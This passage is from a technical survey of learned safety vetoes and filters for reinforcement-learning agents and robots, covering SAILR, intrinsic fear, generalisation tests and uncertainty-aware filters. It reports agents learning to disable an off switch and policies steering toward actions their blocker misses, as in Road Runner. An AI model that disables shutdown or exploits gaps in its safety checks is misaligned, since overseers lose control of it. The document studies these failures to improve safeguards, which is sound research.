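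Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In another test, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two algorithms learned to avoid it. In a test with an off switch, however, the two algorithms that had avoided the whisky learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone.

If the log contains the proposed action instead, even Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment. Relabelling therefore lets the task policy learn what follows from its proposals, but also which dangerous proposals the veto allows. Recording executed actions isn't a complete solution either. The proof that Q-learning ignores interventions assumes that the system executes every action in every state again and again, but a veto that always blocks an action prevents this.

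### Training a policy to work without the veto

Some builders want to remove the veto after training, for example because it needs too much computation. SAILR, the method of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, is designed for this. It blocks a proposal only if it is riskier than the fallback by more than a margin $\eta$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a^{\text{fallback}}) > \eta$$

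Suppose a proposed action has a risk of 0.52 and the fallback's action has a risk of 0.50. A veto with a fixed threshold of 0.2 would block the proposal, although the fallback is hardly any safer. SAILR with a margin of 0.05 allows the proposal because the two risks differ by only 0.02.

After a veto, the fallback controls the machine, but the task policy's training record ends there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy always does better by avoiding the veto. This requires every state to have at least one action that the veto allows. Otherwise the policy may collect rewards on the way to a state where a veto is inevitable.

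Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the discounted probability of failure *after* someone removes the veto:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le Q_{\text{risk}}(\text{start},\text{fallback}) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the estimated risk of using the fallback from the start. The number $\sigma$ allows for places where the critic's estimates are too low to be consistent with the risk equation, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified training problem.

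With a discount of 0.99, the middle term is 1 when $\sigma + \eta$ is 0.01, so the bound rules nothing out. To keep that term at or below 1 per cent, $\sigma + \eta$ must be at most 0.0001, and $\sigma$ must cover every safe state and action, including those missing from the data. The highest possible return at this discount is 100, yet the last term means that a policy only 0.1 short of the best return could fail 10 percentage points more often.

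A second bound limits the lost reward to $2p/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the discounted probability that the veto would interrupt the best policy. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. A veto that wrongly blocks many actions therefore makes the final policy worse, even after the veto is removed.

In the experiments, a simulated point robot had to circle at speed within a narrow area, and a two-legged robot had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three constrained-optimisation methods, one of which used a conservative safety critic. On the running task, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

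In the running task, a simple veto based on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the policy trained under it was consistently unsafe once the veto was removed. The absence of violations during training can therefore be entirely due to the veto. Wagener and colleagues think the simple veto probably left the agent with no permitted action in some states. Policies trained under vetoes that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without them.

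Recent work on humanoid robots also removes the filter after training. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with an additional reward term and reports that a real humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. *HULK* (2026) trains the policy on its own proposals while the simulator executes the filtered ones. Part of its reward depends on the size $d$ of the correction, in radians:

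$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{0.5^2}\right) - 1$$

The penalty is −0.04 for a correction of 0.1 and −0.63 for one of 0.5, before scaling. Because small corrections are barely penalized, the policy has little incentive to eliminate them. The paper acknowledges that the ideal safety guarantee doesn't hold when the policy runs without the filter. Both papers use filters built on control barrier functions, so their results provide little evidence about removing a veto learned from sparse examples.

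Other methods keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the task policy trains and operates with the same learned filter and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### Lowering the reward without blocking anything

A danger classifier can also influence the task policy without stopping any action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a *fear model* $F$ to predict whether a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. The learning algorithm subtracts the prediction from its usual target:

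$$y = y_{\text{usual}} - \lambda\,F(s')$$

After a catastrophe, the method labels the last few states before it as dangerous and earlier states of that episode as safe. The fear model always trains on equal numbers of both and keeps its old danger examples, so it continues to flag dangerous states to the policy after the accidents stop. This addresses the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues later saw in Pong, but catastrophes have to happen before the fear model can learn from them.

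In a toy game, the player earned more the higher it climbed on a hill and died if it went over the edge. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning and a neural network kept returning to the edge, while agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In a cart-pole balancing task, the results depended on how many steps before a catastrophe counted as dangerous. In unsuccessful runs, the warning came only in the last five steps, too late to correct the movement.

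Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three Atari games tested. The agent had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it died about as often as the ordinary agent. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade deaths for points, which can happen whenever the points are worth more than the penalty.

They also prove that an accurate fear model reduces the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is how often the best policy visits danger states. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent, this bound is 0.005 for the $\lambda$ of 0.5 used in the Atari games and 0.4 for the 40 used on the hill. A penalty large enough to outweigh any reward for approaching danger can also make the agent avoid places that the best policy would visit.

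### Why training finds the veto's errors

A veto stops an agent from earning points by acting unsafely, except where the veto makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can attempt 1,000 different dangerous shortcuts, and the veto blocks all but one of them. A shortcut earns 10 points if it succeeds and 0 if it is blocked, while ordinary behaviour earns 1. At first the agent tries all the shortcuts equally often, so the veto's miss rate is 0.1 per cent.

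If the veto blocks 999 of 1,000 possible shortcuts, training makes those 999 less likely and the remaining one more likely, until the agent takes it every time. The veto hasn't changed, but it now misses 100 per cent of the agent's attempts. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. The Road Runner agent found a gap in its blocker this way, even though it received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

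Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of getting around an intervention. A policy can choose an action that doesn't trigger it, as in this example, or move to states where the intervention is less restrictive. The second matters especially for learned vetoes, which are least reliable in states their training data didn't cover. If those states offer more reward, training will lead the agent towards them.

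The selection effect should be weak when dangerous actions bring no reward. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone brought no points, and the blocker continued to work. Crashes also brought no reward in the car tasks of Oh and colleagues, so those experiments are a mild test of their learned filter. The direct evidence for the effect comes mainly from Road Runner and small artificial environments, but the mechanism requires only a reward for a dangerous action and enough exploration to find a case the blocker misses.

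Vetoes can become less frequent during training because the policy has learned to act safely, or because it has learned unsafe actions that the filter misses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and much less later in training. The car also drove for longer before large errors ended the episode, which supports the first explanation. To tell the two apart, builders need to count accidents as well as vetoes for as long as the policy is learning.

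### What weakens the effect, and at what cost

Retraining the veto as the policy changes closes gaps that the agent has found, but each new example of a miss is an accident unless a person or a simulator catches it first. Retraining also changes the environment in which the task policy learns, whereas Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed filter. If the log records the actions the policy proposed, old entries can become wrong, because a shortcut that the new veto blocks is still logged with the reward it used to earn.

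*FAITH* avoids training the task policy on outdated entries by using only fresh experience. Its safety critic and filter still reuse older data, including unsafe steps, to prevent forgetting.

Penalties for vetoed proposals make the agent attempt fewer dangerous actions, which lowers the chance that it discovers one the blocker misses. They don't help once the agent has found one. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 1 lowers the value of the 999 blocked shortcuts from 0 to −1 but leaves the successful one at 10. Penalties also apply to false blocks, so the agent learns to avoid some safe actions that would have earned more.

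Limiting how much the policy may change in each update gives people more time to notice a new kind of accident. One standard measure of the difference between two policies is relative entropy. If it is limited to 0.01 per update, the probability of an action in some state can rise from 0.1 per cent to only about 1 per cent in one update, but the action could be almost certain after a few dozen. Applying the same limit to the total distance from a fixed, tested policy would cap the probability at about 1 per cent throughout training, but it would restrict improvements at the task just as tightly.

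## Testing the veto on states its training data never covered

The veto can encounter several kinds of distribution shift even if the task policy stays the same. Each kind requires the veto to have learned something different, so a veto that works on new floor plans may still fail on a wet floor.

| What is new | Example | What the veto must have learned | What to keep out of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
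| The place of a known hazard | A staircase in an unfamiliar house | What the hazard looks like and how near is too near, in any room | Whole rooms, maps or levels |
| The behaviour that leads to a known hazard | A robot that reverses towards the stairs | Where an action leads, whichever policy proposes it | All data from some policies, or from later stages of training |
| The dynamics or the body | Worn brakes, a longer arm | How friction, weight or shape changes the outcome of an action, and what their values are now | Whole friction levels, faults or robots |
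| The wording of a constraint | "Avoid the moka pot", after training on "avoid the milk box" | Which things in view the words refer to | Objects, colours and sentence patterns |
| The kind of hazard | A vase that falls when the robot pulls away the book under it, after training on collisions only | Something general about harm, from another source | A whole category of accident |

The training data contain no examples of a new kind of hazard, so a veto that catches one must rely on something learned elsewhere, for instance from a model pre-trained on large collections of images and text. In the other cases, the data contain the hazard, and the veto has to recognise it in a new form.

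Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a veto will pass the others. The Pong blocker worked on agents that were not in its training data, but they all played on the same screen. SQRL's critic still worked when the same robot had to learn a faster gait.

### Holding out whole environments

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold out a random share of the data. This makes a veto look better than it is, because a camera that records ten frames a second produces long runs of nearly identical images. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the veto can classify the second correctly by having memorized the first.

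Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *EnvTrap*, a dataset of hazards for household robots, by setting aside a fifth of the scene templates for testing. The dataset contains 28,600 recorded runs based on 143 templates, or 200 runs per template on average. If the researchers had set aside a fifth of the runs at random, every template would almost certainly have appeared in both the training and the test data.

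Counting environments rather than frames also shows more accurately how much a test can prove. Suppose a veto makes no mistakes on 10,000 frames from 20 unfamiliar kitchens. If the veto either works or fails in each kitchen as a whole, the test has produced 20 results, not 10,000. By the same calculation as for held-out catastrophes, the veto could still fail in up to 14 per cent of kitchens. With no mistakes in 1,000 kitchens, the limit would be 0.3 per cent. The builder also needs separate environments for setting the threshold, because a threshold tuned on the test kitchens can't be fairly tested on them.

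Randomly chosen test environments still come from the same range as the training ones. Testing for a real shift requires choosing environments outside that range. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) did this with a cart that balances a pole. Its safety critic learned from simulated poles with lengths between 0.4 and 0.8, then had to handle one of length 1.

### Lava on unfamiliar maps

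In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of maps, then gave them one attempt at each unseen map, with no further learning. Each map was a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping into the lava, and the attempt ended after 50 steps if it had done neither. In one version the agent saw the whole map. In a harder version it saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it and uncovered the rest as it moved. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

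The task policy was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. After training on 1,000 maps, it behaved perfectly on those maps but still walked into the lava on some it hadn't seen. The lava looked the same and the rules hadn't changed, so this was about the smallest change a test could make. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar gridworlds, so training on more maps can solve the problem if a builder can obtain enough of them.

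One of their remedies was a blocker trained on labels from a simulator, rather than from a person as in Saunders and colleagues' work. During training, the system stored every state and action, labelled by whether a catastrophe immediately followed. A separate network then learned to predict these labels. On an unseen map, the blocker checked the task policy's actions in ranked order, starting with the highest, until one passed. If none did, the attempt ended, which is safe in a gridworld.

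Their other main remedy was an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. They averaged the values that nine networks gave to each action and took the action with the highest average. In one of their examples, one network gave its highest value to stepping left into the lava, but that step did not have the highest average. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one network values that step at 0.9 and the other eight value it at −0.8, the average is −0.61. This works as long as the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same few maps may share some, and averaging can't remove those.

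Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes on unseen maps, even with very few training maps. According to the paper, though, with more than 100 training maps the agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen maps than the plain agent did, possibly because too many false blocks ended attempts early. OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group to which most of the researchers belonged, wrote in a less detailed summary of the study, however, that the remedies didn't reduce the share of maps solved.

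### A jump that cannot be undone

Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. They removed every obstacle except lava, which left six actions: left, right, three kinds of jump, and doing nothing. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combined the five agents from each set either by majority vote or by averaging their preferences.

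The combined agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent. They did slightly better with 10 training levels, but not significantly better overall. Networks trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network to discourage memorising, did worse than the ordinary agent.

The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference. In the gridworld, the fatal action comes exactly one step before the catastrophe. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava about five steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air changes where it lands. Another explanation, from OATML's summary, is that combining agents can make successive actions incoherent, since different agents may win the vote from one step to the next. That matters in a game with momentum but hardly at all in a gridworld. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and both could be true.

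Kenton and colleagues tested their blocker only in the gridworlds, so the CoinRun result is direct evidence only about ensembles. But a blocker of the same design would probably also fail in CoinRun, because its labels would mark the jump itself as safe.

A safety critic is meant to assign the risk to the jump. But on an unseen level, it has to predict from the image that this particular jump will fall short, which is much harder than detecting that the next square is red.

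### Disagreement as a short-range warning

Even though the ensemble didn't make the CoinRun agent safer, it gave some information about when the agent was in trouble. Each of the five agents estimates how much reward is still to come. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five estimates into one alarm score,

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

with adjustable weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They used it to predict whether a catastrophe would occur within a given number of steps, on 1,000 unseen levels.

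With 10 training levels and a one-step warning period, using both the mean and the disagreement gave clearly better predictions than using the mean alone. The benefit was smaller with a ten-step period, and also with more training levels. With or without the disagreement, catastrophes one step away were much easier to predict.

The researchers propose using the score to call for human help. In CoinRun, a warning one step before the lava comes when the agent is already in mid-air and nobody can save it. Such a warning is more useful where the last step can still change the outcome. This is true in the gridworld, but the blocker already helps there.

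### Changed dynamics

When the dynamics change, the picture may not change at all. A car travelling at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of about

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is now the friction, not the mean of the value estimates. At 20 metres per second, that is 20 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 1$ and 51 metres on a slippery one with $\mu = 0.4$. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the same image at the same speed is safe on one road and fatal on the other. A veto can tell them apart only if it learns the friction from recent experience or receives it as an input.

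MESA takes the first approach. It assumes that a robot's failures stay the same, such as its head hitting the ground, while the movements that lead to them change. The critic learns from past records of several environments and then adapts to a new one using a small dataset from it. Ordinary training would look for one critic that fits all the old environments as well as possible. MESA looks for parameters $\theta$ from which the critic can adapt quickly:

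$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

$L_i$ is the critic's error on data from environment $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The sum counts the error *after* one step of adaptation to each environment, so a starting point that is mediocre everywhere but improves fast can minimize the sum. Training a starting point this way is called *meta-learning*. The adapted critic then determines when a recovery policy takes over, as in Recovery RL.

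Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a running robot had lost all power in a joint that had never failed in training. MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. Its advantage over a critic trained on all the old data together was largest for the running robots and small in two navigation tasks, probably because the change in dynamics in those two tasks hardly altered which movements were safe.

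The critic had already seen data from the new environment, however. For the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, the adaptation dataset contained 40,000 steps with about 2,400 violations, all recorded in the test environment while the robot moved at random. The reported violation counts do not include these. Performance held up with a quarter of this dataset and declined with an eighth, which would still contain about 300 violations if the proportion stayed the same. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but the owner of a real robot that has just lost a motor would have to let it fall several hundred times, or find records from another robot with the same fault.

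MESA also did better than the jointly trained critic when joints lost only part of their power, although every fault in training had been a complete loss. This is encouraging, but a weakened joint is a milder fault than one with no power. Another method, CARL, had few violations on the running tasks mainly because its robots hardly moved forward, so comparisons should count completed tasks as well as violations.

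Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, take the other approach and give the filter information about what has changed. Their learned safety value for a car takes the friction coefficient and the shape of the track ahead as inputs. They trained it on simulated tracks with friction between 0.4 and 2.0 and tested it on 11 track shapes not used in training. The car stayed within the track at every friction level tested, even when the track and the friction changed together. The filter's intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate for filters built specially for each test track, and the car was at most 0.09 metres per second slower than with those filters.

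They then installed the filter in a full-size car. A professional driver tried to approach the edge of the track, and an autonomous racing program also drove the car, so the test covered two very different kinds of behaviour. In every session, the car's centre of gravity stayed within the track boundaries while the car was driven close to the limit of its tyres' grip.

This is the section's best result for a learned filter under changed conditions, but the tests were favourable. The filter had a physical model of the car, the friction levels lay inside its training range, and it received the correct friction value. Sahin and colleagues point out that a filter designed for more grip than the road provides can overestimate the set of states from which the car can recover. The filters in Cao and Bansal's tests failed on a slippery patch for this reason, as they had received no information about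 it.

### An unfamiliar robot

A new robot body changes the dynamics and the space the robot takes up. The same hand movement can be safe for one arm but drive another arm's elbow into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* tests this with five simulated two-armed robots that carry out five tasks, such as placing bread in a basket or stacking bowls. A drink carton stands in the way, and the program that plans the robot's movements ignores it. In each of five rounds, the filter trains on four robots and then runs on the fifth without adjustment, so that each robot is the unfamiliar one once.

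On average, the robots hit the carton in 64.1 per cent of runs without a filter. The filter reduced this to 39.8 per cent on robots it had trained with and to 49.8 per cent on unfamiliar ones. It therefore kept about three fifths of its benefit when the body was new. The averages hide large differences:

| Robot | Collisions without a filter | With the filter, robot in the training data | With the filter, robot unfamiliar |
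|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |

The filter that had never trained with the Piper made collisions slightly more common on that robot. On the ARX-X5 and the UR5-WSG, the filter did better when it had not trained with the robot, which is hard to explain except by chance or differences between training runs. Each figure in the last column comes from one trained filter and 250 runs, so a gap of four or five points may mean little.

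The Aloha-AgileX's figure is impressive because the robot completed few tasks, which gave it fewer opportunities to hit a carton. It completed 24 per cent of its tasks without a filter, but only 2.2 per cent with a filter trained on that robot.

The Franka-Panda was the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm, while the other robots have six. With the filter, its collisions fell slightly and its task success rose from 40.4 to 45.2 per cent. Three simpler versions of the filter, which lacked explicit information about each arm segment's motion, its position relative to the scene, or both, all made collisions more common on this robot.

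Training on more robots seemed to help. The collision rate on robots not used in training was 54.4 per cent with filters trained on one robot and 49.8 per cent with filters trained on four, though results varied enough between filters for the ranges to overlap. The test robots were left out only when training the safety part of the system. The pre-trained encoder that processes the camera images and joint positions may have been trained on data from all five robots. The carton and the tasks were the same in training and testing.

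### New words in a familiar instruction

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests whether a filter can follow safety instructions about things it wasn't trained on. The filter uses the encoder of π0.5, a pre-trained robot policy that combines camera images, text and the robot's own position. On top of that encoder, it learns a safety value and a fallback from instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle" or "grasp the blue cube".

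In the tests with obstacles, each scene contained two objects, and the instruction named only one as forbidden. The robot headed for the forbidden object in one run and for the permitted object in another. A good filter stops the first movement and allows the second. In the stacking tests, the robot's controller always reached for the wrong block first, and the filter had to redirect the robot to the block named in the instruction.

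| Task | What was new | Measure | Familiar version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | Objects | Hit the forbidden object | 26% | 52% |
| Grabbing | Objects | Touched the permitted object | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping | Objects | Hit the forbidden object | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | Objects | Touched the permitted object | 56% | 70% |
| Stacking three blocks | Colours | Grasped them in the right order | 80% | 82% |
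| Stacking four blocks | Colours | Grasped them in the right order | 64% | 44% |
| Stacking three blocks | Colours and shapes | Grasped them in the right order | 80% | 72% |
| Stacking three blocks | Colours and shapes, with the wrong shape in the instruction | Grasped them in the right order | 80% | 64% |
| Stacking three blocks | Shape, with both blocks the same colour | Grasped them in the right order | 80% | 62% |

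New colours made no difference with three blocks. The grabbing results are much worse than the individual percentages suggest, because the robot touched the permitted object only 8 percentage points more often than the forbidden one when the objects were new, compared with 48 points when they were familiar. If these tests used 50 scenes, like the paper's main comparison, the 8-point gap could easily be chance, and the filter may hardly have distinguished the two objects. In the wiping task, the filter allowed more of both kinds of contact.

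With three blocks, one is the base, so grasping either of the other two at random would give the right order about half the time. The 82 per cent for new colours is well above that. The 62 per cent when only shape identified the block is weak evidence that the filter used shape, although the paper concludes that it used both colour and shape. The robot finished stacks less often than it chose the right block. With new colours, it completed 42 per cent of the three-block stacks and none of the four-block ones.

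When the instruction named a cube and the scene contained only cylinders, the filter often matched by colour instead. Whether that is a success depends on what the user meant. Guessing the nearest match might be sensible when the instruction is to avoid something, but it might be better to stop and ask when the instruction is to pick something up.

All these tests put new nouns and adjectives into familiar sentence patterns. According to the paper, the filter handles only the types of constraint it trained on: avoiding an object and approaching one. An instruction such as "keep the bottle upright" belongs to neither type.

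### What pre-trained representations add

Many researchers hope that pre-training will make up for gaps in a veto's training data. A safety critic may have been trained on three obstacles, while its encoder has processed images and descriptions of a huge range of objects. If the encoder already represents a moka pot and a milk box as things a robot could knock over, the critic has less to learn. The paper notes that the test objects in the language experiments probably appeared in the encoder's pre-training data, so the experiments were a favorable test of this idea.

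The evidence that the veto works on states outside its training data is mixed. The result did not change for new colours, and collisions fell on four of the five unfamiliar robots, but forbidden contacts doubled in the grabbing task. The choice of encoder also matters. When CrossSafe replaced its encoder with one that lacks explicit three-dimensional positions, the collision rate on unfamiliar robots rose from 49.8 to 53.8 per cent and task success fell from 29.4 to 16.7 per cent.

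Better representations would not solve everything. One filter in the language experiments received every object's exact position from the simulator, along with an explicit code for the forbidden ones. On familiar objects, it still let the robot hit a forbidden object in 46 per cent of grabbing runs, the same rate as the filter that used camera images and text. In the wiping task, exact positions reduced collisions from 72 to 48 per cent of runs. So the grabbing filter's main weakness must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the learned safety value or the fallback. Recognising an object is also not enough to predict how it will move, as with the stiffer M&M's bags in the tests by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy.

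A pre-trained model can also judge danger directly, without a critic on top. The same paper showed eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, 250 scenes in which a robot was violating an instruction and 250 in which it was not. The results of four of them show the range:

| Model | Violations detected | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
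| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% |

The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed more than 40% of violations, even though it only had to detect ones that had already happened. Newer models may do better. Some of the errors may come from the images, since a single view often can't show whether an arm is touching a bottle or passing in front of it.

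Qwen3-VL-8B classified every scene as safe, but Liu and colleagues turned it into an effective veto by training it further on pictures of scenes paired with proposed actions and their consequences. Their scenes come in sets of three that share the same objects and instruction, such as clearing a desk. In the safe scene, the robot can remove an object without harm. In the trap, that object supports something heavy, which will fall if the robot removes it. In the look-alike, the heavy object stands beside it, so the arrangement is just as unusual but the action is harmless. A veto that only reacts to unusual scenes will block the action in both the trap and the look-alike, so the look-alike reveals its false blocks.

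Without the veto, five robot policies caused the hazard in 83.4 per cent of trap scenes on average. The veto lowered the rate by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and by 62.9 points on physical robots, while success in safe scenes stayed above 77 per cent in simulation. Liu and colleagues report that the veto also reduced hazards in the templates they had held out. The two studies gave the model different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that pre-training alone didn't make this model a usable veto and that adding examples of hazards did.

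The held-out templates are new scenes, but the dataset has only seven categories of hazard, including falling objects, collisions, hot pans and unsuitable materials in microwaves, so a split by template may leave all seven in the training data. A harder test would withhold every microwave scene and then check whether a veto trained on falls and collisions stops a robot from heating a metal bowl. To pass, the veto would have to apply something learned in pre-training, that metal is dangerous in a microwave, to an action nobody had labelled for it.

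## Detecting unfamiliar states and intervening in them

A veto with no data about metal in microwaves can't reliably estimate the danger of heating a metal bowl. But a builder can give it a second trigger, so that it also intervenes when its danger score has too little support in the data. If $U$ measures that lack of support and $\tau_U$ is the limit on it, the fallback takes over when

$$D(s,a) > \tau \quad \text{or} \quad U(s,a) > \tau_U$$

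$U$ should measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, and exclude randomness in the environment. If a robot has dropped a slippery ball in half of 10,000 attempts, the next attempt is unpredictable, but the estimated 50 per cent risk is reliable. If the robot has never held the ball, the same estimate is a guess. The danger score is the same in both cases, so the veto needs $U$ to distinguish them.

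### What the estimators compute and what they cost

The most common estimator is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which tend to agree where the data constrain them and may extrapolate differently elsewhere. Every network has to run at every step. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network, but runs it several times on the same input, switching off different random parts each time, and measures the spread of the outputs.

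An *evidential* network estimates its own uncertainty in a single run. In the version from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the network outputs a best estimate $m$ and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they describe which averages and which levels of noise are plausible. The expected noise is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and the uncertainty about the average is

$$U = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

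Here $\nu$ acts as a count of observations. If the expected noise is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.5 for $\nu = 1$ and 0.05 for $\nu = 10$.

*SEVI* gives the running times of four safety critics on a real robot:

| Critic | What it computes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Danger score only | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | Danger score and spread over repeated runs | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | Danger score and disagreement among critics | 8.2 ms |
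| Evidential | Danger score and uncertainty from one run | 2.6 ms |

The robot chose an action every 100 milliseconds, so even the ensemble was fast enough. The difference in computing time would matter more with larger networks or a robot that had to act more often. A world model can also supply an uncertainty estimate, usually from an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. In Cao and Bansal's tests, a filter with such an estimate took 17.4 milliseconds per step, about the same as a latent filter without one.

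The evidential network needs little compute, but it produces $\nu$ like any other output, and no training example shows what $\nu$ should be in an unfamiliar state. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) concludes that the method is a heuristic and not an exact measure of uncertainty. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) finds the estimates unreliable, partly because they don't shrink to zero even with unlimited data. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that training can also stall, because examples to which the network assigns no evidence hardly change it.

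A veto can tolerate some error in the uncertainty estimate because it only compares the estimate with a limit. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes these methods' estimates as relative, not absolute. A relative estimate can still be useful if it ranks unfamiliar states above familiar ones and the builder sets the limit from recorded runs.

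### Treating unreliable predictions as failures

A latent filter learns its safety values from runs that the world model generates, so it also learns from the world model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car heading for a forbidden region that no training run had entered. The world model predicts that a car driving into the region jumps to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter learns that driving there is harmless.

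Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help much here, because the safe place does look familiar. The filter Seo and colleagues built, UNISafe, therefore scores the step that leads there. Each of $K$ networks predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together. The second is the average spread within each prediction, which the networks attribute to chance.

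Suppose two networks predict normally distributed positions whose means are 1 unit apart. If both standard deviations are 1, the predictions largely overlap and $u$ is 0.12. If both are 0.1, $u$ is 0.69, practically the maximum for two equally spread predictions. The variance of the two predicted means is the same in both cases.

Three further steps turn this score into a filter:

1. **Set a limit $\epsilon$.** Conformal calibration chooses a limit that the scores of held-out runs seldom exceed. With both of its tolerances at 10 per cent, for example, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that a new run from the same source has no more than 10 per cent of its steps above the limit.
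2. **Add the uncertainty to the state.** The filter works with the pair $(z,u)$ and a new margin, $\min\{l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If the failure classifier gives a scene a margin of 0.8 but the uncertainty is 0.2 above the limit, the margin with $\kappa = 1$ is −0.2, so the scene counts as a failure.
3. **Solve the safety equation over both.** The value becomes negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid both known failures and unreliable predictions. The fallback learns to steer away from both, and can do so before the robot reaches unfamiliar ground.

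The calibration guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of unfamiliar states that score below $\epsilon$, because there are no examples of those states to calibrate on.

The new margin also makes it harder for the fallback to exploit the world model's errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds the same uncertainty term to its own filter for this reason.

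### Simulated blocks and a real Jenga tower

In the first test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line. None of the 1,000 training runs left that strip, so the filter had no example of a failure. It still missed only 5 per cent of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the filter's limit by 0.3, the filter missed 57 per cent of the unsafe states, and when they lowered the limit by 0.3, it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the safe ones. A filter that judged only how familiar the predicted state was missed 44 per cent of the unsafe states.

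This test suited the method because the training data covered only safe driving, so an unfamiliar state was almost always unsafe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model trained on 3,000 runs, some safe and some not. The researchers then tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

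| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter with a conservative loss | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with the entropy score | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

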